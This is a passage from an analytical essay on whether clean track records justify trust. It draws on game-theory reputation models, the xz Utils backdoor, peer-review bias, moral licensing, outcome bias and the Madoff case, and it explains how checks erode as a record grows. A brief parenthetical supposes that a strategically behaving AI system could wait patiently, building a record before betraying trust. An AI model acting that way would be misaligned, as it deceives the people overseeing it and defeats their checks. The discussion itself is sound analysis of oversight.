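3. Telling the truth first is therefore worth 56% of the second stake to an enemy.
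4. It costs the enemy the chance to inflict a loss at the first decision. If the decision maker expects the truth from friend and enemy alike, that loss would be the whole of the first stake.

The enemy therefore starts with the truth if the second stake is at least $1/0.56$, or about 1.8 times, the first. The decision maker then learns nothing from the true advice and is still 90% sure afterwards. If the two stakes are equal, the enemy does better by lying immediately, and one true answer proves that the adviser is a friend. (For a second stake between about 1.07 and 1.8 times the first, an enemy lies some of the time, and a true answer is partial evidence.)

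The same honest answer can thus be proof of good faith or worthless as evidence, depending on what the adviser expects to come next. This is why starting someone on small stakes exposes an enemy only if the later stakes are not too much larger. The treasurer's transfer is a thousand times the size of a 1,000-dollar payment, so an enemy could handle such payments honestly to get the chance to steal the transfer.

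Sobel also reached a more hopeful conclusion, that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An enemy who is building credibility gives true advice, and the person who acts on it benefits. Likewise, whatever the treasurer was planning, the association's suppliers got their money a thousand times.

### What the clean payments rule out

If the board thinks there is a 10% chance that its treasurer is an opportunist who would take the million, Bayes' theorem gives the chance after a clean record:

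$$P(\text{opportunist} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{0.10 \times L}{0.10 \times L + 0.90}$$

Here $L$ is the probability that an opportunist would have produced the same record. We assume an honest treasurer would certainly produce it, so $L$ is also the likelihood ratio. If an opportunist behaves perfectly while the sums are small, $L$ is 1, and the chance that the treasurer is an opportunist stays at 10% after any number of small payments. If an opportunist has a one-in-ten chance of slipping in each round, then 20 clean payments make $L = 0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and the chance falls to 1.3%.

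| How often an opportunist slips | Chance of an opportunist after 20 clean payments | After 1,000 clean payments |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| 1 payment in 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| 1 payment in 100 | 8.3% | under 0.001% |
| 1 payment in 10 | 1.3% | practically zero |

A clean record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an untrustworthy actor would have misbehaved and the misbehaviour would have been recorded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person making payments is an opportunist, and that opportunists slip on one payment in ten while honest people never do. After 20 payments with no reported slip, that chance falls to 1.3% if the board hears of every slip, but only to 3.8% if it hears of half.

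The board should therefore look for occasions when the treasurer could have gained by stealing, rather than count payments. For example, she may once have had sole control of 500,000 dollars from a property sale for two weeks and taken none of it. If an opportunist would have taken the money four times out of five, that one occasion lowers the chance that she is an opportunist from 10% to 2.2%. A clean record of 1,000 small payments would lower it less if opportunists misbehave only once in 1,000 payments.

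Some opportunists are unpredictable even to people who understand their incentives. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may have found a way to read a target's messages. Acting on the messages gives the spy an advantage but reveals that the spy is reading them. The paper opens with the example of the tennis player Andre Agassi, who learned to read an opponent's serve and said the hard part was hiding this from him. Agassi ignored what he knew for most of the match and saved it for the points that mattered.

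In the model, a listening spy waits but has some chance of striking in every round, so a quiet round is weak evidence that nobody is listening. Suppose the target loses a tenth as much by sending a misleading message as it could lose, at most, to the spy in a round. If it starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a spy is listening, one quiet round lowers that to 22% or less. The target then writes more openly, which makes striking more tempting. The board faces a similar problem if it trusts its treasurer with more money after each quiet year.

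### Reputations that wear away

The enemy in Sobel's model loses all credibility after one lie, because the decision maker always finds out. But outsiders usually see only rough signs of what someone did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that under such conditions nobody can keep a reputation forever for behaviour that goes against their own interests.

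Suppose a treasurer's suppliers complain in 10% of months when she is careful, because banks also cause delays, and in 40% of months when she is careless. Some treasurers are careful by nature. Others prefer to save effort and are careless half the time. If the board is 50% confident that a new treasurer is careful by nature, a month with complaints lowers its confidence to 29%. If years of good months have raised its confidence to 99%, the same complaints lower it only to 97.5%.

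A treasurer with an excellent reputation therefore loses very little from one careless month, and she faces the same temptation every month. Resolving to always be careful doesn't solve the problem, because if the board expected both kinds of treasurer to be careful, it would blame the bank for every complaint, and she would lose nothing by being careless. Her lapses eventually lead to so many complaints that the board learns which kind she is.

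This helps observers in the long run, but the theorem gives no date by which they will know an actor's type. Until then, a reputation can give its owner a reason to behave well and still mislead everyone else. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new doubt, such as the possibility that an actor's type changes. For example, customers who know that a firm might have changed hands never become so sure of it that they ignore bad service.

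In the model in Pei's *Trust and betrayals* (2021), no seller is committed to honesty. Every seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts her, and sellers differ only in how much good work costs them. Buyers know this but may trust a seller anyway, because they only need to believe that good work is likely enough. If buyers gain as much from a good purchase as they lose from a bad one, a 50% chance of good work is enough.

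A patient seller does best by working well until her reputation is high, cheating for a while, and then working well again to rebuild it. If she cheats too often, buyers permanently stop trusting her. Suppose cheating earns 1 per sale, while good work earns 0.8 for a low-cost seller and 0.4 for a high-cost one. A high-cost seller can average about 0.62 if buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, but no more than 0.4 if they know her costs are high.

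These buyers can reasonably trust sellers without believing that any of them are honest. But every sale in the model is the same size, so a seller always has future sales worth protecting. If buyers later trusted her with something worth more than all those sales, she would no longer have that incentive to deal honestly.

### The volunteer who took over xz Utils

Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of a widely used piece of free software by improving it, and then hid a backdoor in it. The software, xz Utils, compresses files and is part of many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

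According to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code) on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reports that the same account wrote over 500 patches for several projects, which made it look like any other contributor.

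In the spring of 2022, strangers began complaining that Collin worked too slowly. One, who used the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. When Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, another, called Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. Many of the complainers' email addresses have not been found anywhere else online, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin. At the end of June, Collin told the mailing list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

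By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published their first release and redirected reports from an automated bug-finding service to their own address. They took over the project's website in January 2024.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor, disguised as test files, and published it in a new release the next day. It would have let an attacker run commands on an affected computer without logging in. Jia Tan and several unknown accounts then urged the makers of Linux versions to adopt the new releases, which reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor by luck while investigating why a program was using more processing power than it should, and warned Debian on 28 March.

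The record had been spotless for almost 28 months, although some changes from mid-2023 onward may have been preparation for the attack. It was good evidence of Jia Tan's skill but almost none of good intentions, because an attacker who needed Collin's trust would have sent the same useful patches as a genuine volunteer. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models how people delegate to AI systems, likewise treats honesty and ability as separate unknowns. Jia Tan also had little to lose, because an unpaid post is worth little to an attacker compared with access to potentially millions of computers, the scale described in The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*.

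Promotion also removed a check on Jia Tan's work. Jia Tan had earned the record with early patches that Collin could accept or reject, but a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval.

The 2022 complaints might have been a better guide than the patches. Several people seemed to agree that the project needed a new maintainer, but if one person or team ran all the accounts, Goldman's result about dependent witnesses implies that they counted as one opinion. A request for more power can also be informative. If one in ten honest treasurers would ask for sole authority over a very large transfer, and half of all opportunists would, the request alone raises the board's estimate that its treasurer is an opportunist from 10% to 36%.

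Even so, Collin was overworked and needed help, and plenty of honest volunteers become maintainers this way. The case shows how a good record can mislead, but not how often, though Securelist reported that the Open Source Security Foundation had found similar attempts on other projects.

It is also possible that nobody planned the whole operation from the start. The malicious changes came outside Jia Tan's usual hours. Securelist considers three explanations: a team with a three-year plan, one person with several identities, and a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. The apparently fake accounts that complained in 2022 count against the third explanation, unless their complaints were a coincidence. If the third is right, Jia Tan did the early work in good faith and the motive changed later. Collin's trust would then have been reasonable when he gave it, and the malicious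 changes would still have followed.

### How much calculation to expect

The models describe people who betray whenever they gain from it, but many people don't. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson ran experiments on the hold-up problem, in which one person invests first and the other can then take most of the proceeds. Promises and threats both reduced the problem, but promises were more credible. Their explanation is that people care about fairness and about doing what they said they would. On this account, a fair-minded person's promise to share is easier to believe, while their threat to punish unfairness is harder to believe.

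Most treasurers may be like this, in which case 10% is much too high a starting figure. If a board had good reason to put the chance of an opportunist at 1 in 2,000, the risk of theft would be below its 0.1% threshold. But that confidence would come from what the board knows about treasurers in general, or about this one's character, and the board would have been just as confident before the first payment.

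Game theory can't supply the starting figure, as Kreps and Wilson acknowledge. Small changes in the doubts they assumed rivals had greatly changed how the game went, and they suspected that a clever choice of doubts could produce almost any result. They also acknowledge that their model makes reputation unusually fragile, and therefore unusually valuable. The model shows that imitation can be rational, but it doesn't estimate how many people attempt it.

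A long pretence also takes a lot of time and effort. Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on unpaid work, and most thieves would look for something quicker. (An AI system that behaved strategically might find waiting much easier.) Waiting is easier for a salaried treasurer because the association pays her in the meantime, but she still has to resist every smaller temptation. Many dishonest people can't, and a long record is likely to expose them.

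The board's 10% may therefore cover two kinds of opportunist. Say there is a 9% chance that the treasurer is the impatient kind, who slips one time in ten, and a 1% chance that she is the patient kind, who never slips. After 20 clean payments, the chance that she is either kind falls to 2.3%. After 1,000, it falls to 1.1%, and nearly all of that is the chance that she is the patient kind. This is much lower than 10% but still eleven times the board's threshold, and another thousand small payments would not lower it.

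## How observers weigh a good record

Researchers have studied how much weight people give a record, as distinct from how much it deserves, by showing people the same paper, act or decision with different background information. If the judgments differ, something other than the thing being judged must have affected them, though that is not always a mistake.

### The same paper under two names

Academic journals ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much an author's reputation affects these reviews. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at the same institute. Smith is a Nobel laureate who had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some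 saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so that a famous name could not influence who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
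| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Part of the gap could come from reviewers using evidence sensibly. Reviewers can't check everything in a paper, and a laureate's papers may well be better on average than a beginner's. By Bayes' theorem, reviewers should combine their own reading of a paper with what they expect from its author, and give that expectation more weight if their reading is unreliable.

A simple model shows how large a gap this could justify. Let $\sigma$ be the typical error in a reviewer's reading, $\tau$ the typical variation in quality among one author's papers, and $D$ the difference in quality between Smith's average paper and Inoua's. If all these follow bell curves and reviewers differ only in their errors, changing the name should shift their estimates by

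$$\frac{\sigma D}{\tau^2}$$

standard deviations. The shift from 65% to 23% is about 1.15 standard deviations. If reviewers' errors are as large as the variation among one author's papers, $D$ has to be 1.15 times that variation to justify the whole gap. If the errors are twice as large, about 0.6 times is enough. Neither figure is absurd, so the rejection rates alone do not prove that the reviewers were irrational.

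Other effects of Smith's name are harder to justify. Reviewers who saw it gave higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. Reviewers with many citations of their own were influenced about as much as the rest, although they presumably needed the name less. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves a judge's opinion of things the judge hasn't examined.

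Even a reviewer who used the author's name rationally could mislead the editor. The editor wants to know what the reviewer found in the paper and can look up the author's reputation separately. If three reviewers each adjust for the name, the editor counts it three times. With three independent reviewers, the chance that most would recommend rejection is 72% under Inoua's name and 13% under Smith's. Journals can avoid this by hiding authors' names from reviewers.

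The effect may be larger or smaller in other cases, because the experiment used one paper, one journal and two authors at opposite extremes of fame. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on the subject are scarce, usually cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. The penalty for being unknown was less robust than the reward for being famous. Reviewers who learned Inoua's name from the invitation and still agreed to review were milder, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name.

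### When good deeds excuse a wrong

A reputation can also affect how people respond to wrongdoing. *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) examines when a person's earlier good deeds make observers more willing to excuse later misconduct, an effect psychologists call licensing.

Observers excused a blatant wrong only if the person's good deeds were in a different domain. For example, they were more forgiving of sexual harassment by a man who had fought drug use among adolescents, but not by one who had fought sexual harassment, because he seemed hypocritical. When it was unclear whether the behaviour was harassment, good deeds in either domain made observers more forgiving.

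Merritt, Effron and Monin, in *Moral Self-Licensing*, explain this pattern by distinguishing two ways in which good deeds can help:

- **Moral credits** work like money in a bank. Observers accept that the act was wrong but feel that the person has earned some leniency.
- **Moral credentials** change how observers interpret the act. If a manager who has worked to recruit minorities promotes five White employees and passes over two Black ones, observers are more likely to believe that he was judging competence.

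The experiments partly support this distinction. Observers excused an ambiguous act after good deeds in the same domain because they no longer thought the act was wrong. They also excused it after good deeds in a different domain, but their view of the act did not change.

Only credentials involve an inference about what happened, and that inference can be sound. Suppose the treasurer pays an unusually high price to a firm owned by her cousin, and a dishonest treasurer is five times as likely as an honest one to make such a payment. If the board previously thought there was a 10% chance that she was dishonest, it should now raise that to 36%. If her record had already lowered the chance to 1.3%, the payment raises it only to about 6%, and the board would be right to interpret the payment more charitably.

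The board risks using the same credentials again and again. Merritt and colleagues point out that a credit is used up, whereas credentials could in principle excuse any number of acts that could be innocent. If the treasurer makes three such payments, for independent reasons, the chance that she is dishonest rises from 1.3% to more than 60%. A board that judges each payment only against her original record will put the chance at 6% each time and never become suspicious.

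Credits are harder to justify as evidence. An employer who knows that a man campaigned against drugs learns very little about whether he will harass his colleagues, and nothing about whether he did so on a particular day. Having done a lot of good may be a moral reason to reduce someone's punishment, but it doesn't make it any safer to leave him in charge.

Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting* reports nine studies of how people judge someone who has done both good and bad deeds. A good act only partly offset a comparable bad one, so a person who dropped litter and then picked up the same amount still received some blame. Picking up twice as much made little further difference. People also judged someone more harshly for doing good and then harm than for doing harm and then good. Inferences about character explained much of this. Making amends suggests remorse, while a good deed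 before a wrong may look like an attempt to buy permission.

People are also less forgiving if they belong to the group at risk. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which heterosexual participants thought ambiguous treatment of gay people was less discriminatory if the person responsible had, for instance, attended a gay rights parade. The effect was weaker among gay participants. In another study, a White speaker said he wasn't racist before making a potentially offensive remark about African-Americans. The disclaimer made him seem marginally less racist to White participants but significantly more racist to Black participants. A claim to good character is weaker evidence than a good deed, but both results suggest that a board should ask the people who would bear the loss how much they trust the treasurer.

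### Permission to deviate

In a 1958 account of leadership, the American social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that members of a group earn what he called idiosyncrasy credit by contributing to its work and conforming to its expectations. Members with enough credit can later break with custom in ways the group would not tolerate from a newcomer. Each unwelcome departure uses up some credit, and a member who runs out loses standing.

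The theory helps explain how conformists can become reformers. If a treasurer proposed abolishing her association's paper ledger in her first week, the board might suspect that she didn't understand what it was for. After ten years of keeping the ledger properly, she could make the same proposal and expect the board to consider it, because her conformity would be evidence that she knew the system she wanted to change.

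Ten years of obtaining second signatures don't show how she would act without one, but they might also seem to earn her an exemption from the requirement. Idiosyncrasy credit encourages this mistake because, by definition, people earn it through one kind of conduct and use it for a different kind.

### Whether good deeds make people behave worse

Most research on moral licensing is about people who excuse their own wrongdoing. If doing good makes people feel entitled to do wrong, the treasurer's good record could weaken her motives for behaving well, and the fourth premise would become less secure as her record grew longer.

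In the best-known experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some participants the chance to choose a well-qualified Black candidate for a job. Those participants were then more willing than others to say that a different job, in a police force with racial tensions, would suit a White person better. Many similar findings followed. *A meta analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 59% of the time.

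Later work has given these findings much less support. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of Monin and Miller's studies with 932 people and found no consistent effect. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated randomly chosen studies from the literature online, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. The table shows the results for 25 findings.

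| Result | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
| Good deeds led to worse behaviour | 73% | 8% |
| Good deeds led to better behaviour | 4% | 20% |
| No significant difference | 24% | 72% |

The original studies were also small. If the true effects were the size that Donnelly and colleagues measured, the typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting its effect. Yet 73% of these studies succeeded, so many failures are probably missing from the literature.

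Other reviews suggest that the effect may occur in some circumstances. *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) pooled 217 results and found the effect reliable only in studies that measured later harmful behaviour rather than a lack of helpful behaviour. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared studies in which others could see what participants did with studies in which nobody could. After correcting for missing negative results, it estimated an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when people were observed and almost exactly zero when they were not.

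This could explain why online replications failed. It also implies that people relax their standards after a good deed mainly because they expect an audience to be lenient. However, the comparison is between different studies, and those with an audience may have differed in other ways. Rotella and colleagues consider the evidence about private motives inconclusive.

The failed replications should therefore reassure the board somewhat. A good record does not seem to cause bad behaviour in general, and the evidence that people stay consistent with their record is at least as strong. But these studies tested whether people excuse themselves, so they are not direct evidence against Effron and Monin's finding that observers excuse others. Effron and Monin reproduced their main result in a second study, and Johnson and Ahn's work independently supports the idea that good acts partly offset bad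 ones. The evidence on observers is much more limited, though, and mostly concerns strangers in written descriptions. The effect may be weaker when observers have money at stake.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

A track record is a list of outcomes, and people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this tendency in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

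Judging by results can be reasonable when observers don't know what the decision maker knew. How much a result should change their opinion depends on how often good and bad decision makers get that result. Suppose 8% of patients die under careful surgeons and 16% die under careless ones. One death then doubles the odds that a surgeon is careless. One survival raises the odds that a surgeon is careful by only about a tenth, because most patients survive under either kind of surgeon.

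Baron and Hershey ruled out this defence by telling participants all the relevant probabilities. In a later experiment, they also said that hospital staff carried out the procedure, so the result could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Participants still expected physicians whose decisions had turned out well to be more competent in future. The difference was only 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, but it appeared among people who said that the outcome should not affect their prediction.

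The last experiment came closest to the board's problem. Students imagined that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for them both, and that each would win 20 dollars if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. After the classmate tried both decks, each student said how willing they were to let the classmate choose again. Of the 56 students whose classmate had won twice, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 55 whose classmate had lost twice, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

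In some versions, the students rewarded the worse decision. If the classmate starts with the unknown deck and draws a red card, the chance of another red from that deck is about two in three by Laplace's rule, so switching to the half-red deck is a mistake. After a black card, the chance of a red is about one in three, so switching is right. The classmate switched in both cases, and the students preferred the classmate who had switched wrongly and won.

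Unlike self-licensing, outcome bias has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The experiment tested only one medical case. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

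In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, most participants thought they should consider the outcome. Only 44 thought it should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. Telling a board about outcome bias may therefore not be enough, because its members may not agree that it is a bias.

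Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which random investment results also changed people's trust in financial agents. As in the near-miss experiments, people who get lucky gain a reputation for good judgment. Others begin to trust them after one or two decisions, although it would take a long run of independent decisions to distinguish luck from skill.

### Reputation in international crises

In these experiments, people gave too much weight to a name, a good deed or a lucky result, but some political scientists think national leaders largely ignore the past when a threat is serious. The dispute matters because governments have fought wars partly to protect their reputations. A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation.

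The American political scientist Daryl Press argued in 2005 that leaders judge a threat by asking whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. On this view, backing down in one crisis does little damage to a country's credibility in the next. His evidence comes from records of what leaders said during repeated confrontations. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over the status of West Berlin and let them pass. Western leaders continued to take his later threats seriously as Soviet military power grew, though they should have dismissed them if broken threats destroyed credibility.

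Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) argue in *What American Credibility Myth?* that reputation matters. In their study of a broad range of historical disputes, countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge as those that stood firm or fought. Countries that fought and won faced fewer challenges. The effect was strongest for the same opponent, but other countries also became more likely to issue challenges. The effect also lasted after a new leader took office, so observers evidently transferred the reputation from one leader to the next. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite research showing that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms.

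They give two reasons why sceptics might miss such effects. One is that leaders may discuss an opponent's resolve without mentioning the past behaviour that shaped their view of it. Similarly, a board member who calls the treasurer "reliable" is drawing on her record even if nobody mentions the 1,000 payments.

The other reason is that reputation may matter most before a crisis begins, when a government considering a challenge has little other evidence. Once the crisis starts, it can watch the opponent's diplomacy and troop movements, so the past should count for less. Challengers may also adjust their demands, asking for a lot from a country they think is weak and very little from one they think is strong. The two countries might then resist equally often, and a researcher who looked only at crises would wrongly conclude that reputation had made no difference.

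Sceptics can reasonably explain the statistics without reputation. A country may give in because it is weak or cares little about the issue, and opponents would then have the same reasons to challenge it again, even if they ignored its past. Researchers can adjust for military strength, but it is much harder to measure how much a government cares about a particular island. The effect persists under new leaders, but this does not settle the matter because a country's power and interests often persist too.

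The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence and timing. Press studies how leaders reasoned once they faced a threat, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo study whether a challenge came at all. Both could be right if governments use a country's record to choose their targets and then rely on newer information. Researchers still disagree about whether past behaviour itself influences the choice of target, or only seems to because weak countries keep giving in.

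Even when a record influences observers, it may be a poor guide. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its leaders had seen Britain negotiate or withdraw elsewhere, and the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, later cited examples from Suez to Rhodesia. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the case to show that a reputation for weakness can invite an attack. But Britain saw the Falklands as different from its other colonies and sent a fleet to retake them. Saddam Hussein likewise inferred from American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia that the United States would not accept the casualties needed to overthrow him, but it invaded Iraq and overthrew him in 2003. Both governments judged their opponent by its record in places where it had cared less about the result.

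## Past compliance used in place of scrutiny

The reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name may have gone too easy on his paper, but they did read it. A good record can also persuade people to allow a new action without checking it, and they may later forget that nobody checked. Suppose the treasurer's board makes her an "approved payer" after her 1,000 clean payments, and its rules let approved payers skip the outside accountant's review. She sends the million dollars abroad. At year's end, the auditor sees a transfer marked "approved" and counts it among the payments the accountant verified.

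This is trust laundering, which has three steps:

1. An actor earns a status through past compliance.
2. The status exempts a new act from a check that it would otherwise have faced.
3. People then treat the act as if it had passed that check.

A board that skips a check on a foreign transfer and remembers doing so has taken a risk, which may be reasonable, and it will probably ask the foreign bank to confirm that the money arrived. If the board instead treats the transfer as verified because the previous 1,000 payments were clean, nobody has a reason to look again. The unchecked transfer is then counted as another clean payment, which helps to justify the next exemption.

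A board that extrapolates honestly from earlier payments says that it is relying on them and has not checked the new transfer. The board may be wrong, but anyone can see the basis for its decision and object. In the accounts, the only difference between this and claiming to have checked the transfer may be whether someone marks the payment "exempt" or "verified".

Trust laundering, unlike plain deception, doesn't require a false statement such as a forged signature from the accountant. It is true that the treasurer made 1,000 payments without a known fault, that she is an approved payer, and that the rules excuse her from the check. A thief could exploit the exemption, but counting an honest treasurer's transfer as verified would be just as unsafe.

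Reputation laundering is different because it hides a bad past. A company with a history of fraud might change its name, or pay for a hospital wing so that people associate it with something better. An investigator can expose this by looking into the company's history. That wouldn't work with the treasurer, whose history may be as good as it looks.

Trust laundering can happen without anyone intending it. The board wanted to save on fees, a clerk applied the rule, and the auditor remembered when "approved" meant someone had checked. Each acted reasonably on what they knew. At Rogers, software lowered a risk rating because earlier changes had gone well. In the xz Utils case, test versions of Linux included code that only Jia Tan had needed to approve.

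### How a clean record keeps itself clean

The earlier calculations gave the treasurer credit for 1,000 trials. Suppose instead that the board checked her first 50 payments and then a random 5% of the other 950. If none of these roughly 97 checks found a problem, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on her failure rate, ten times the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean checks.

If she cheats at random in 2% of payments, she will cheat about 20 times. The chance that none of the 97 checks catches her is

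$$0.98^{97} \approx 14\%$$

If the board had checked every payment, her chance of a clean record would have been less than one in 500 million. She can also improve her chances by learning how the board works. If she is honest for the first 50 payments and then cheats in 19 of the other 950, each theft has a 5% chance of being sampled, and her chance of a clean record is $0.95^{19}$, or about 38%.

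The board checked less because the record was clean, and the record stayed clean partly because fewer checks find fewer problems. This feedback loop can run for years. For example, if the person it oversees makes 100 payments a year, the board might check all of them in the first year and halve the rate after every clean year.

| Years in the post | Clean payments on record | Payments checked | Upper bound if every payment counts | Upper bound from the checks |
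|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 300 | 175 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 500 | 194 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The total number of checks never passes 200, however long she stays, because 100 + 50 + 25 and so on adds up to 200. Nearly all of them date from her first few years, so they are poor evidence about any later change. If she starts stealing two payments a year in year six, the board has about an 88% chance of catching none of the ten thefts by the end of year ten.

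Some failures come to light even if nobody checks for them. A supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, so even the 903 unchecked payments are decent evidence that the treasurer pays real suppliers. But nobody complains when she pays a supplier who doesn't exist, so the same ledger can be much weaker evidence that she isn't stealing.

### Merchants who did not check

In *The Dark Side of Reputation*, Kadens (2019) tests whether reputation can keep a market honest without much help from courts, using English court cases and merchants' letters from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The merchants dealt face to face and gossiped constantly about each other's credit, so reputation should have worked well among them.

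Over about a year from November 1605, 18 clothiers in Suffolk sold 147 cloths, mostly on credit, to a young man named Thomas Moxon. None of them seems to have known him before. They asked an agent in London, who asked another agent, who believed Moxon was honest. They also asked John Skynner, the merchant who was exporting the cloth, and he praised Moxon. Moxon then left the country owing them 1,343 pounds.

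The clothiers had assumed that Moxon was a citizen of London and a member of the Merchant Adventurers, a company with a monopoly on part of the cloth trade, but he was neither. They could have asked the company's members about him, or learned at the Custom House that he had never exported anything in his own name, but they did so only after he had gone. Moxon's reputation also made it risky to ask whether he deserved it. When one clothier, John Ranson, voiced doubts while Moxon was still buying, Skynner and his partner allegedly berated Ranson for damaging Moxon's good name.

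In 1608, a group of Amsterdam merchants insured part of a ship's cargo for 2,200 pounds. The bill of lading listed silks and velvets, and the insurers accepted the usual packing for such goods as proof of the contents, although no independent person had looked inside the crates. The cargo was waste paper and soap, and the shippers had arranged for the ship to sink.

Some men kept their standing even after being accused or found guilty of fraud. A court found the London merchant Maurice Llewellyn guilty of a fraud involving his former apprentice, yet his guild repeatedly asked him to serve as warden. Edward Moore was accused of sending a nearly bankrupt cloth dealer to buy goods on credit and then taking the goods himself. He argued in part that a royal pardon covered whatever he had done. Two years later, he became mayor of his town. Kadens suggests that cheating Londoners may even have improved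 his reputation there.

People who knew the truth had reasons to keep it to themselves. One merchant's agent learned that a trader's credit was worthless, avoided him, and asked the merchant to keep the matter secret. When the trader failed, others who had not known about his credit lost money.

Some people did suffer from damage to their reputation. A cattle buyer named Grigg complained that after a seller accused him of planning a fraud, neighbours who used to trust his word for 40 pounds or more would hardly accept his written bond for five. Grigg said it was the seller who had cheated.

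In these cases, merchants trusted a buyer's good name instead of checking, though they often relied on hearsay and signs of wealth rather than a long history of compliance. The evidence comes largely from what the parties told courts, and Kadens thinks that two of the three main cases, including Moxon's, were probably not the planned bankruptcies that the creditors alleged. Nobody knows how common such frauds were. The cases therefore can't show that reputation usually failed, but they show that experienced merchants could skip easy checks when a buyer seemed respectable.

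### Bernard Madoff and his regulator

Bernard Madoff had a well-known business trading shares and a much more secretive one managing other people's money. The second was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years and conducted two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business.

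The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated how it had missed the fraud. As he told the Senate in his *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the most important step in examining a suspected Ponzi scheme is to verify the trading with an independent third party. SEC staff came close to doing so several times:

- In 1992, they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which securities. They got the records from Madoff instead of from the company.
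- During the first of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body, for trading data. They never sent it, and said that the data would have taken too long to review.
- During the second, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades reported no activity in his account for the period in question. The assistant director who received this reply did not follow it up, and the examiners said they never saw it.
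- In the investigation that followed a detailed complaint in 2005, the NASD reported that Madoff had held no options on a particular date. Staff took no further steps. They also drafted a letter about the European firms supposedly on the other side of his trades, and then decided not to send it.

Madoff's standing is the most likely explanation for some of the SEC's failures. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), Kotz says that staff were "too trusting" and that many people didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff spent hours with junior examiners, dropping names and telling them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. When examiners caught him in contradictions, they often just asked him to explain and accepted implausible answers.

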